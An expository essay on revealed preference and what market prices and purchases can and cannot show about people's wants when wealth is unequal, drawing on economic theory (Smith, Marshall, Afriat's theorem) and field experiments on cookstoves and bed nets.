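# What prices and trades show about what people want when wealth is unequal

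## What market choices are taken to show, and where wealth enters

Economists and government agencies often infer what people want from what they buy. Economists call this method revealed preference. When a person chooses one option over others that were available, an observer concludes that the person ranks it at least as high as the rest. Paul Samuelson formalized the idea in 1938. It now underlies much of consumer demand theory, as well as cost-benefit analysis, in which officials compare a policy's gains and losses in money. Machine-learning researchers draw a similar inference when they estimate a person's goals from behaviour. The inference is most reliable for a single buyer and weakens when an observer compares buyers who differ in wealth, since a high bid can come from a strong want or from having money to spare.

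Suppose two people bid at auction for one dose of a medicine. The poor buyer has wealth of 10,000 and would gain 0.2 units of utility, a measure of how well off a person is, from the dose. The rich buyer has 100,000 and would gain 0.05. For both, the utility of wealth is its natural logarithm, so losing a tenth of their wealth would lower each buyer's utility by the same amount. Each will bid up to the price at which the utility lost by paying equals the utility gained from the dose, which is about 1,813 for the poor buyer and 4,877 for the rich buyer. The rich buyer wins the dose despite gaining only a quarter as much utility from it as the poor buyer would.

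Neither buyer has made a mistake. The poor buyer offers 18 per cent of her wealth, while the rich buyer offers less than 5 per cent of his. If the rich buyer had only 10,000 and still gained 0.05 from the dose, his top bid would be about 488.

### The terms

In this literature, a preference is a ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher, but this doesn't tell us how strongly they prefer it or why. Utility assigns numbers to the ranking. Ordinal utility records only the order of a person's options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water hold the same information as 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also records the size of the differences, so the two sets of scores describe different people. The second person cares a great deal about getting tea but little about whether the alternative is coffee or water. The theory of how consumers choose when outcomes are certain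 needs only ordinal utility. The medicine example needs cardinal utility and a common unit for both people, because it says that one person gains a quarter as much as another. Some economists doubt that such a unit exists.

A budget set is all the combinations of goods a buyer can afford at given prices and wealth. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something. A dose at 4,877 is inside the poor buyer's budget set, since she owns 10,000 and could match her rival's bid. But the price is above her WTP, and she declines because the money has to cover other things. Her refusal is good evidence that she ranks the other things 4,877 would buy above the dose, but it is no evidence that she wants the dose less than he does.

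The marginal utility of money is how much an extra unit of money adds to a person's utility, and economists usually assume that it falls as wealth rises. Under logarithmic utility, it is inversely proportional to wealth, so one more unit of money adds about 0.0001 to the poor buyer's utility and about 0.00001 to the rich buyer's. A buyer's bid is roughly the utility they would gain from the item divided by their marginal utility of money. An observer who sees only a high bid therefore cannot tell whether the buyer would gain a lot from the item or has a low marginal utility of money.

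### Smith's coach and Marshall's shilling

Adam Smith distinguished effectual demand from absolute demand in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Effectual demand comes from people willing to pay a good's natural price, which is just enough to cover rent, wages and profit at their ordinary rates. Absolute demand also includes the wants of people who can't pay that price. Smith's example is a very poor man who might like to have a coach and six, a carriage drawn by six horses. The man has a demand in a sense, but nobody will ever bring a coach to market to satisfy it, so his wish doesn't appear in any record of sales.

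Wealth also matters among the people who can pay. Smith observed that when a good runs short, some buyers will offer more rather than go without, and the price rises with the size of the shortage or the "wealth and wanton luxury" of the competitors. Among competitors equal in wealth and luxury, he wrote, the bidding is more eager when the good is more important to them. He used this to explain the price of necessaries in a famine or a blockaded town. The two buyers of the medicine do not meet his condition, since one is ten times as rich as the other.

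In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall wrote that a shilling measures less pleasure to a rich man than to a poor one. He gave the example of two clerks deciding whether to ride to work in the rain. The clerk on £100 a year will walk in heavier rain than the clerk on £300, because he will miss the fare more afterwards.

Later in the book, Marshall supposes that at a fare of twopence the better-paid clerk takes a hundred rides a year and the other takes twenty. Each stops at the ride that is only just worth twopence to him. Twopence therefore measures the utility of the last ride for both men, but the poorer man gets more utility from his twentieth ride than the richer man gets from his hundredth. Marshall concluded that a price measures marginal utility to each buyer individually, but not marginal utility in general.

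Marshall still used money as a measure. Suppose a thousand people in Sheffield and a thousand in Leeds each have about £100 a year, and each pays a £1 tax. Marshall argued that in groups of that size individual peculiarities offset one another, so the injury will be about as great in one town as in the other. He also held that most of the events economists study affect the different classes of society in about equal proportions, in which case differences of wealth cancel out as well. He allowed exceptions, such as the failure of a bank whose shareholders are richer in one town than in the other.

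The argument about averages is sound for groups of similar income. The claim about classes is an empirical assumption, and it fails wherever one class gains from something and another loses. It is especially likely to fail for auctions, because bidding sorts buyers partly by wealth. Averaging over a thousand medicine auctions between rich and poor buyers would not reduce the tilt towards the rich.

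### The case for relying on choices

Economists still use purchases as evidence partly because purchases can be observed. Marshall held that nobody can measure another person's mental states except through their effects. But if a man hesitates between spending a few pence on a cigar, a cup of tea or a ride home, an observer may say, without a theory of pleasure, that he expects equal pleasure from each. Marshall compared money to the chemist's balance. He conceded that money was a rough and imperfect measure, but said it had made economics more exact than any other social science.

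Purchases also cost the buyer money, which discourages exaggeration. Anyone can tell an interviewer that a new medicine would mean the world to them, but a person who pays 1,813 for it gives up everything else the money would have bought. Buyers therefore have to weigh this want against all their others, which they don't have to do when they only say they want something.

*Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* (Woodford, 2017) describes the dominant approach in economics, since at least Vilfredo Pareto, as evaluating a change by people's own preferences and not by what a planner might think good for them. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, quotes two possible reasons for this that the economist Ian Little gave in 1949. One is that people are on the whole likely to be happier the more they can have what they would choose, and the other is that it is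 simply a good thing that they should be able to have it. Under the first reason, a choice is evidence of what will make someone happier and can mislead, while the second applies however the choice turns out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tests the argument in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007) by imagining a city called Paretoville where everyone has the same income and wealth. If informed residents will pay only a certain amount for a computer or an insurance policy, officials don't help them by making them pay more. Sunstein then extends the point to the poor. Suppose people will pay only $60 for a health plan because they are not rich, but would pay $120 if they had twice the wealth. Forcing them to buy it at $120 still leaves them worse off in their own judgment, and the remedy for their poverty is more resources.

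This is a strong argument, but it covers only cases in which the person who gets the good also pays for it. Sunstein contrasts these with the case of a worker in a wheelchair who would pay at most $100 to have a sink lowered, which would cost her employer $200. In money terms, the change is a net loss of $100. But the worker may well gain more in welfare than the employer loses. Her $100 limit doesn't settle the question, because she may be unable to afford more.

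Even if everyone had the same wealth, people could still make choices that leave them worse off. Ferreira cites research on preference reversals, framing effects and failures of self-control, which shows that people often don't behave as deference to choice assumes. Sunstein gives the example of a very wealthy New Yorker who pays $1,000,000 for a summer home in Aspen, then misses her friends and hardly uses it. She wrongly predicted how much she would benefit from the home, and would have been better off keeping the money.

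### What prices do well

Prices can be useful even where they are poor measures of want. The classic statement of this is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week. Statistics cannot carry such knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences.

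In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails. Users see that tin has become more expensive and use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose other users then economise too, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from tin. Very few of the people involved know the original cause, and they don't need to. Hayek likened them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He thought the adjustments went in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he did not think they were perfect.

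The medicine example fixes the supply at one dose, but his argument brings out that bids of 4,877 and 1,813 give manufacturers a reason to make more. If a dose costs 1,000 to produce and competition keeps the price close to cost, both buyers get one, and the poor buyer's lower bid does her no harm. If it costs 3,000, she goes without however many doses the factories make, like Smith's poor man who wants a coach he can't afford.

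In Hayek's example, tin moves to where firms can employ it "more profitably", and in the next sentence he calls this the more urgent need. The more profitable use does meet the more urgent need if the final buyers are about equally rich. If they are not, the highest bidder may not be the person with the greatest need, as in the auction. This only slightly weakens Hayek's case that prices coordinate strangers, since that case rests on prices spreading news about scarcity, but it would defeat a claim that prices rank the strangers' needs.

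### From a purchase to a population

Using market data to infer what a whole population wants takes several steps, and each step needs its own assumption.

1. From a purchase to a ranking. The rich buyer pays for the dose, and an observer concludes that he ranks it above the money. This assumes a reasonably stable ranking behind his choices, so that he would not reverse himself tomorrow at the same price.
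2. From a ranking to a want. Someone who never buys the medicine may dislike it, or may live a day's journey from the nearest pharmacy. The observer has to know the choice set, meaning the options the person could actually have taken, and what the person knew about them.
3. From a want to a sum of money. Treating 1,813 as the size of the poor buyer's benefit assumes that the most she would pay is the right measure of it, when one could instead ask the least she would take to go without.
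4. From separate sums to a total. An analyst who adds the two bids, or who ranks them, assumes that a unit of money counts the same whoever holds it.
5. From a total to one corrected for income. An analyst who rejects equal counting can give the poor buyer's money more weight. That takes a figure for how fast the marginal utility of money falls as wealth rises, and the two bids do not supply one.
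6. From buyers to everyone. Some people have no money to bid with, and some things they care about have no market. Any estimate of those wants has to come from other evidence, on the assumption that it tracks what the missing bids would have shown.

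## Testing whether one buyer's choices fit a preference

Inferring a ranking from a purchase assumes that the buyer chooses according to a stable ranking. One purchase can't test this assumption, because some ranking will fit any single choice, but several purchases at different prices can. For each shopping trip, an observer records the prices and the bundle bought, meaning the quantity of every good. The observer then calculates what the bundles from the other trips would have cost at those prices. If the buyer could have afforded one of them, the observer infers that she ranks the bundle she bought at least as high. If the other bundle would have cost less than she spent, the observer infers that she ranks her own strictly higher, because she could have had the other bundle and a little more besides. Finally, the observer looks for cycles, which are chains of these rankings that lead back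 to where they started.

The test assumes that the buyer would always like a little more of something. Without some such assumption, every record of purchases passes, because a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, 2024).

Suppose a buyer shops twice for two goods. On the first trip, the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, and she buys two of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4), for 10. On the second trip, the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys (4, 2), again for 10. Each time, she buys more of the more expensive good. The bundle (4, 2) would have cost only 8 on the first trip, so she ranks (2, 4) strictly above it. But (2, 4) would have cost only 8 on the second trip, so she also ranks (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4), and no single ranking allows both.

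### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

This buyer breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which Samuelson stated in 1938. Under WARP, a buyer who picks one bundle when she could have afforded a second, different one never picks the second when she could have afforded the first.

WARP compares bundles two at a time and can miss longer cycles. In the next example, a buyer makes three trips, each time spending 4 on one unit each of two goods.

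| Prices of tea, bread and cheese | She buys | Cost of tea and cheese | Cost of tea and bread | Cost of bread and cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | tea and cheese | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | tea and bread | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | bread and cheese | 3 | 5 | 4 |

She ranks tea and cheese above tea and bread, tea and bread above bread and cheese, and bread and cheese above tea and cheese. No two of these trips contradict each other, so she satisfies WARP, but the three together form a cycle. The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, forbids cycles of any length. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, note that WARP is enough for two goods and that longer cycles start to matter with three.

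SARP is too strict about ties. Suppose both goods cost 1 and a buyer takes (5, 5) one day and (6, 4) another. Each time, she passed over the other bundle, which cost the same. SARP counts this as a contradiction, though she may like the two bundles equally. The generalised axiom (GARP) allows it. A cycle violates GARP only if at least one of its rankings is strict, meaning that the bundle she passed over was cheaper than the one she bought.

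### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such a record can test only GARP. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains every purchase, meaning that no bundle the buyer could have afforded has higher utility than the one she bought. If the list violates GARP, no utility function that always rises with quantity can explain all the purchases.

The theorem also gives a way to find the function. The record passes if and only if an analyst can assign each trip t a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ so that, for every pair of trips s and t,

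uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle from trip s would have cost at the prices of trip t, and pₜ·xₜ is what the buyer spent on trip t. The number uₜ stands for the utility of the bundle from trip t. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits Hal Varian with showing that λₜ can stand for the marginal utility of money on that trip. The inequality then means that one bundle's utility can exceed another's by no more than the utility of the extra money it would have cost.

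For the buyer who chose (2, 4) and then (4, 2), the rejected bundle was cheaper by 2 each time. The inequalities become u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose she had bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). She would still have spent 10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost 11. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 10 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives any bundle x the smaller of the two trips' values of uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ). For a bundle (a, b), this is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Both of her purchases score 10, and nothing else she could have afforded on either trip scores more.

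A function built this way is always continuous, increasing and concave, which means roughly that extra helpings add less and less utility. The construction produces a concave function from any record that passes GARP, so fitting one does not show that the buyer's marginal utility falls.

The test takes little computation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a standard algorithm for tracing chains can check N purchases in a number of steps that grows with the cube of N. Alternatively, checking whether any values of u and λ satisfy the inequalities is a routine linear programming problem.

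Afriat's theorem starts from a list of purchases, whereas an older problem, which economists call integrability, starts from a complete demand function, which gives the bundle a buyer would choose at every combination of prices and income. Dziewulski and colleagues cite Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa (1971) for the conditions under which a utility function could produce such a demand function. The main conditions concern how purchases respond to a small price change when the buyer gets just enough money to stay as well off as before. For example, her purchases of a good must not rise when its own price does, and the effect of the price of tea on her coffee purchases must equal the effect of the price of coffee on her tea purchases. If the conditions hold, an analyst can calculate the least money she would need to reach a given level of utility at any prices, and use that to recover her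 ranking of bundles. But nobody observes a complete demand function, so the analyst has to estimate one from a limited number of purchases and make assumptions about what she would buy at prices and incomes that were not observed.

### Measuring how far a buyer falls short

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and almost anyone who makes enough choices will fail it. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index between 0 and 1. To compute it, the analyst infers that the buyer preferred the chosen bundle to a rejected one only if the rejected bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

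In the first example, the buyer spent 10 each time and the rejected bundles cost 8. With e at 0.9, the cut-off is 9. Both rejected bundles still cost less than that, so the contradiction stands. With e at 0.8, the cut-off is 8, and neither rejected bundle costs less than that. The buyer could then be indifferent between the two, so the record passes. The contradiction returns at any e above 0.8, so her index is 0.8.

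An index of 0.8 means that the analyst has to shrink the buyer's budgets by 20 per cent to make sense of her choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another measure, the money pump index, which is also 20 per cent here. If a trader could buy each bundle for 8 on the day she rejected it and sell it to her for 10 at the prices of the day she chose it, he would make 4 out of the 20 she spends.

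Exact ties can make the index misleading. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that it may equal 1 even though GARP fails. Suppose the buyer had taken (4, 3) on the second trip. That bundle would have cost exactly 10 on the first trip, so passing it over then counts as evidence, and she contradicts herself when she buys it for 11 while (2, 4) costs 8. But even the smallest cut in the first budget puts (4, 3) out of reach and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

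### Consistency and household wealth

If poorer people's choices were much less consistent than richer people's, their purchases would be weaker evidence of what they want. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested consistency in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. For each decision, the computer drew a random budget line, which set how many points in one account the participant had to give up for a point in the other. After all 25 decisions, the computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant received €0.25 per point in that account.

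The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's violations. Low-income participants' budgets had to shrink by 3.3 percentage points more than those of high-income participants. The gap between older and younger participants was larger, at 5.1 points.

The researchers then compared the index with household wealth, excluding pensions. In the 2013 working-paper version, Choi and colleagues based their main estimate on 517 households, using the score of the person most involved in each household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher went with 18 per cent more wealth (p = 0.017). When they added households whose financial decision-maker was under 35, the figure fell to about 15 per cent. It changed little when they controlled for past income,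 attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, which helps people build wealth. The controls make it less likely that some other trait explains the link, but they can't rule out that being wealthy makes people more careful or comfortable with such tasks. The sample is also small given how unevenly wealth is distributed. A gap of 3.3 points between income groups is too small to justify treating poor people's choices as noise.

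Consistency is also a weak requirement. A participant who always puts every point in the same account scores a perfect 1, even when points there cost more than in the other account and both are equally likely to pay out. When Choi and colleagues used a stricter score that also penalises favouring the more expensive account, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Chen and colleagues asked whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, gave them 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones, and compared the results with each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Customers with higher family incomes did not score clearly better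 on either index, though they did better on a stricter test of the experimental choices. More frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket.

This is evidence against treating the index as a measure of one general ability. A high average can also mean little. Chen and colleagues shuffled each customer's spending shares across their budgets and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 77 per cent of customers passed this test in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket. Some of the inconsistency may come from changing tastes, since customers' preferences between meat and vegetables in spring differed from those in autumn and winter.

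The result also depends on how finely an analyst records purchases. Two earlier studies grouped shop purchases by month and broad category, and found average scores of 0.976 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used barcode records of daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households and concluded that the average household wasted almost half of its day-to-day budget. Their estimate counts inconsistency as waste, but a household that wants soup on a cold Monday and salad on a warm Friday may look inconsistent without wasting anything. Households that reported stress or worry about money chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances. This is another reason not to assume that hardship makes choices worse evidence.

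### What the record leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent record ranks only bundles that the buyer could have afforded. Smith's poor man never has the price of a coach and six, so his purchases would look the same whether he dreamed of one every day or had no interest in coaches. The assumption that more is better puts a coach plus his usual groceries above the groceries alone, but it can't tell an observer how much food he would give up for the coach. A rich man's purchases do carry this information, because he could have bought the coach and either did or didn't. (If he didn't, he may have had reasons other than a lack of interest, such as having nowhere to keep it.)

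Afriat's construction can hide this gap because it assigns a number to every bundle, including those with coaches in them. The numbers for goods far beyond the buyer's budget are extrapolations, and another function that fits her purchases equally well may rank those goods differently. Such functions can also differ in how they rank the bundles she did buy. In the example with (4, 3) and (3, 4), the inequalities still hold if the second u is raised from 10 to 10.5, which ranks (3, 4) higher, or lowered to 9.5, which ranks (4, 3) higher. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that the data show one purchase is preferred to another only when every utility function that fits the data ranks it higher.

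A buyer's record cannot fail the test if prices stay the same and only her income changes. She could have afforded her poorer-day purchases on her richer days, but not the other way round, so her rankings never form a cycle. A utility function equal to the cost of each bundle at those prices will fit whatever she does. For the same reason, if an observer pools the purchases of a rich buyer and a poor buyer who face the same prices, the combined record always satisfies GARP. GARP therefore cannot show that their preferences differ, even if they buy entirely different things.

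A violation is possible only if budgets cross, so that each includes some bundles the other excludes. Even then the test may be weak. Crawford and Tian measured the share of all possible choices that would pass. For one pair of crossing budgets with two goods, it was about 82 per cent, and a third good raised it to about 95. They then ran simulations with prices that varied as much as in grocery data from Denver. With ten purchases and nine or more goods, over 90 per cent of possible choices passed. More purchases made the test stricter, but with 50 purchases and 20 goods, 95 per cent still passed. A pass in a two-good experiment with many crossing budgets is therefore much more informative than a pass on a short shopping record with dozens of products.

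The utility that the test recovers is also only ordinal, because any other utility that ranks the options in the same order fits the same purchases. Researchers face a related difficulty when they infer a machine's or a person's goals from behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same observed behaviour.

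The λs stand for the marginal utility of money, but they can't be used to compare a rich buyer with a poor one. An analyst can multiply all of one buyer's us and λs by 100 and every inequality still holds. Doing this to the poor buyer's numbers makes money appear to matter 100 times as much to her, and the analyst could just as well do it to the rich buyer's numbers instead. The purchases fit either scale equally well. In the medicine auction, the gains of 0.2 and 0.05 were assumptions, and no list of the two buyers' purchases, however long and consistent, could have supplied them.

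## Telling what a buyer wants from what a buyer can do

Even a consistent record of purchases can't show whether a woman who never buys a medicine has no use for it or can't afford it. A machine that infers people's goals from their behaviour can also mistake a lack of money for a lack of interest if it assumes they had options they didn't have.

Economists try to separate the possible reasons for not buying by changing a buyer's circumstances and seeing whether demand changes. The table lists five common reasons and the evidence that would point to each.

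| Why she doesn't buy | What to change or check | What happens if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks cash or credit | Offer a loan at the same price | She buys |
| She doesn't know what the product does | Ask what she believes, then give her the facts | Her beliefs change and she buys |
| She knows the facts but makes a mistake, such as overlooking future savings | Remind her of them or help with the sums | She changes her decision |
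| Someone else controls the household's money | Make the offer to each adult separately, or give her money only she controls | The adults answer differently, or she buys |
| She doesn't want it | Give it to her free | She declines it, sells it or leaves it unused |

One cause of not buying can hide another. If a household lacks both the cash to buy a product and information about it, a leaflet alone won't lead it to buy, and a researcher who tested only the leaflet would wrongly conclude that information didn't matter. So it is better to test the causes in combination.

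### A cookstove in Nairobi

Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, separated what buyers wanted from what they could afford among 1,018 households in low-income settlements around Nairobi. They offered a charcoal stove that works like the traditional kind but has better insulation. It cost $40 in the shops, and the median household earned about $5 a day. The stove cut charcoal spending by 39 per cent, saving about $237 over its two-year warranty.

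To measure willingness to pay, a field officer asked each respondent whether she would buy the stove at various prices until he found her limit. He then opened a sealed envelope containing a random price below $30. If that price was at or below her limit, she bought the stove at that price. Otherwise, she couldn't buy it. Her answer affected whether she got the stove but not what she paid, so she had no reason to understate her limit. The average limit was $12.

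Randomly chosen households could pay over three months, at 1.16 per cent interest a month. The loan raised the average limit by $12.54, to about $25. The other households had a month's notice of the offer, so their lower limits did not simply reflect a lack of cash on the day.

The researchers also tested whether people were overlooking the savings. Every three days for a month, they asked a random group about their charcoal spending, then had them write down what they expected to save over the coming year and how they would use the money. This didn't raise bids, even among households with the loan.

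Missing information is also an unlikely explanation. Over 98 per cent of respondents had already heard of the stove. Those who had seen only the standard flyer expected it to save them about $89 on average over the next year, less than the actual saving of about $117 but far more than they were willing to pay.

Because the prices were random, many people who would never have paid $40 bought a stove, and the researchers could check whether they wanted one. A year later, 98 per cent of the buyers the researchers reached still had the stove, and it was still reducing their charcoal spending. Yet at the shop price, only 0.6 per cent of households without the loan would have bought it, so someone judging by sales records would have thought that hardly anyone in these settlements was interested.

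The experiment did not test how control of household money affected bids. About 95 per cent of respondents were women, and most households bought charcoal at least once a day. A woman who handles the daily charcoal money may have to ask her husband for a lump sum of $15. Paying in instalments would then raise her bid partly by letting her use money she already controls. Grant Miller and Mushfiq Mobarak (2013) studied this effect in Bangladesh by offering stoves to either husbands or wives at random prices. They found that women had a stronger preference for healthier stoves but lacked the authority to buy them.

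### Why a loan changes a bid

Suppose a household lives on 100 a month and can neither save nor borrow. A stove would save it 10 a month for a year, starting next month. If its utility each month is the natural logarithm of what it spends, the most it would pay today is the price p at which

ln 100 − ln (100 − p) = 12 × (ln 110 − ln 100).

The left side is the utility the household loses this month by paying, and the right side is the utility it gains over the following year. Solving gives a bid of about 68. If a lender lets the household pay over the year without interest, it will accept instalments of up to 10 a month, or 120 in total. The household, its tastes and the stove are the same in both cases, so the bid of 68 reflected the difficulty of finding the money in a single month as well as how much the household wanted the stove. In general, if a loan on ordinary terms sharply raises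 someone's bid, the earlier bid didn't measure desire alone.

A household living on 1,000 a month, also unable to save or borrow, would pay about 113 today for the same stove, and 120 with the loan. Credit closes the gap between the two households because the stove's benefit comes as money. It wouldn't close the gap between the two bidders for the dose of medicine, because each buyer's bid was already based on their whole wealth, and a loan that the poor buyer has to repay doesn't make her richer. A loan also doesn't help someone who has no future income to repay it from.

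Bids on credit can also be too high. In Nairobi, a borrower who stopped paying was supposed to return the stove but faced no other penalty, and field officers recovered only six stoves. Someone who never meant to pay could therefore bid as much as she liked. On average, borrowers repaid 72 per cent of what they owed. When Berkouwer and Dean replaced defaulters' bids with the amounts they had actually paid, the loan's effect on bids fell from $12.46 to $4.52. This estimate is cautious because it treats every default as planned, and most defaulters didn't stop paying immediately. Reminding people of the repayments also reduced the loan's effect by $4.19, so some borrowers had probably bid more because they weren't thinking about future costs.

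The loan therefore clearly raised what people were truly willing to pay, but the size of the increase is less clear. The loan was also short. The average bid with credit roughly matched what the stove would save in three months, and most of the savings came later.

Households that stood to save more did not bid more, even with the loan, so selling the stoves to the highest bidders would not have put them in the households that would save the most. The researchers warn against using willingness to pay to measure welfare gains in settings like this one.

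### Bed nets on credit and at a discount

*Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria* (2014) reports an experiment that Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues ran in 141 villages in Orissa, India. They randomly divided the villages into three groups of 47. In one group, clients of a local micro-lender received free bed nets treated with insecticide. In another, clients could buy the nets at full price, either in cash or with a one-year loan at 20 per cent interest. The last group was offered no nets. Each net cost between 173 and 259 rupees, when a day's farm work paid about 50.

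In the villages with loans, 52 per cent of households bought at least one net. Of the 309 buyers, only ten paid cash. Some of the other 299 may have had cash but preferred to keep it for something else. But more than half of the households surveyed before the experiment said that borrowing 500 rupees would be difficult or impossible, and poorer households were somewhat more likely to buy than otherwise similar richer ones. When a later study offered the nets only for cash in comparable villages, few people bought them. A shortage of cash is therefore the most plausible reason for the low demand, although the cash-only study was not part of the original randomisation.

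Some purchases showed little about what the buyers wanted for themselves. In two villages, several clients bought more than 15 nets each to resell. Nor was paying for a net a sign that a household would use it more. When the researchers returned more than a year after the sale, 31 per cent of the nets bought in the loan villages had been used the night before, compared with 45 per cent of the free nets.

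Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, varied the price instead. They randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics in Kenya to offer nets to pregnant women at one of four prices, from nothing to 40 shillings ($0.60). Even the highest price was a 90 per cent discount, but take-up at the clinics charging it was 60 percentage points lower than at the clinics giving nets away.

The researchers visited homes and found that women who got a net free were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. If the women who refused to pay had no use for a net, many of the free nets should have gone unused. Paying might make people use a net more, so the researchers also gave some buyers a surprise discount after they had agreed to the price. The amount a woman finally paid made no significant difference to whether she used the net. However, few women bought at the higher prices, so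 the estimates of use are imprecise.

Cohen and Dupas concluded that the women were probably short of credit or savings. That is plausible, but the experiment changed only the price. A woman who uses a free net values it at more than nothing, but she may still have preferred the food that 40 shillings would buy. In that case, a loan would not have changed her mind. Some laboratory studies suggest that people may also react differently to a price of zero than to other low prices. The same uncertainty affects attempts to value children's lives from what parents will do to get clean water.

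The results of the two experiments also appear to conflict on whether buyers were the people who needed nets most. In Orissa, households where more members had tested positive for malaria were more likely to buy. In Kenya, women who paid for nets were no more anaemic than other patients. But anaemia did not predict purchases in Orissa either, and it has many causes besides malaria, so it may be a poor guide to how much a family thinks it needs a net.

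### Beliefs, duties and the other options

Even with enough money, people choose according to what they believe. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo's choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, since he doesn't know she is alive.

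One reply is that researchers can measure beliefs, as they did in Nairobi by asking people how much the stove would save them. Another is that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no hidden ranking for false beliefs to obscure. Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of revealed preference theory fail. Even if Beck is wrong, the second reply helps little here, because if "she prefers having no net" only means that she doesn't take one, it gives no reason to think she is better off without one.

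The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you worse off, from commitment, where you act because you think something is wrong even if it doesn't affect your own welfare. A buyer acting from commitment may pay extra for coffee from a farm that treats its workers well, even though she expects to be worse off for it. Her payment doesn't measure her own benefit, even if she is rich and well informed.

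Economists can reply that a person's preferences may include other people's welfare or her own moral aims. Adena, Huck and Rasul tested a version of this in a field experiment on charitable giving. At least 80 per cent of people behaved as if they had consistent preferences over their own consumption and their contribution to the charity. This shows that generosity usually doesn't make choices inconsistent. But Sen's point was about whether the giver benefits, and consistent donations don't show that, because they can come from either sympathy or commitment.

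Sen also argued that what people choose can depend on what else is available. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. The second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, which looks like a contradiction. Someone might also accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about him from the offer.

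Both examples become consistent if the analyst describes the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options. But if every detail can count, no choices contradict each other. The buyer who failed the consistency test with two goods could say that buying a bundle on Monday is different from buying it on Tuesday. The analyst has to decide which differences matter and can't determine that from the purchases.

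Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study cases where the act of choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety. They describe options by the sensations those options produce, and combine people's choices with their reported well-being. In experiments on how people treat others, they found that standard choice-based methods mismeasured welfare, but that reported happiness and satisfaction weren't sufficient measures either.

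### When people stop wanting what they can't have

A poor buyer's purchases can fail to show what she wants, but deprivation may also change the wants themselves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. Unlike someone who deliberately decides to want less, the fox doesn't notice that he has changed his mind to suit his situation.

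The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme raised the issue, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions, because they knew no other way to live. If a researcher had offered them a loan for a water supply, they might have turned it down. A researcher who tests desire only by easing a buyer's budget would take that refusal to mean they didn't want one.

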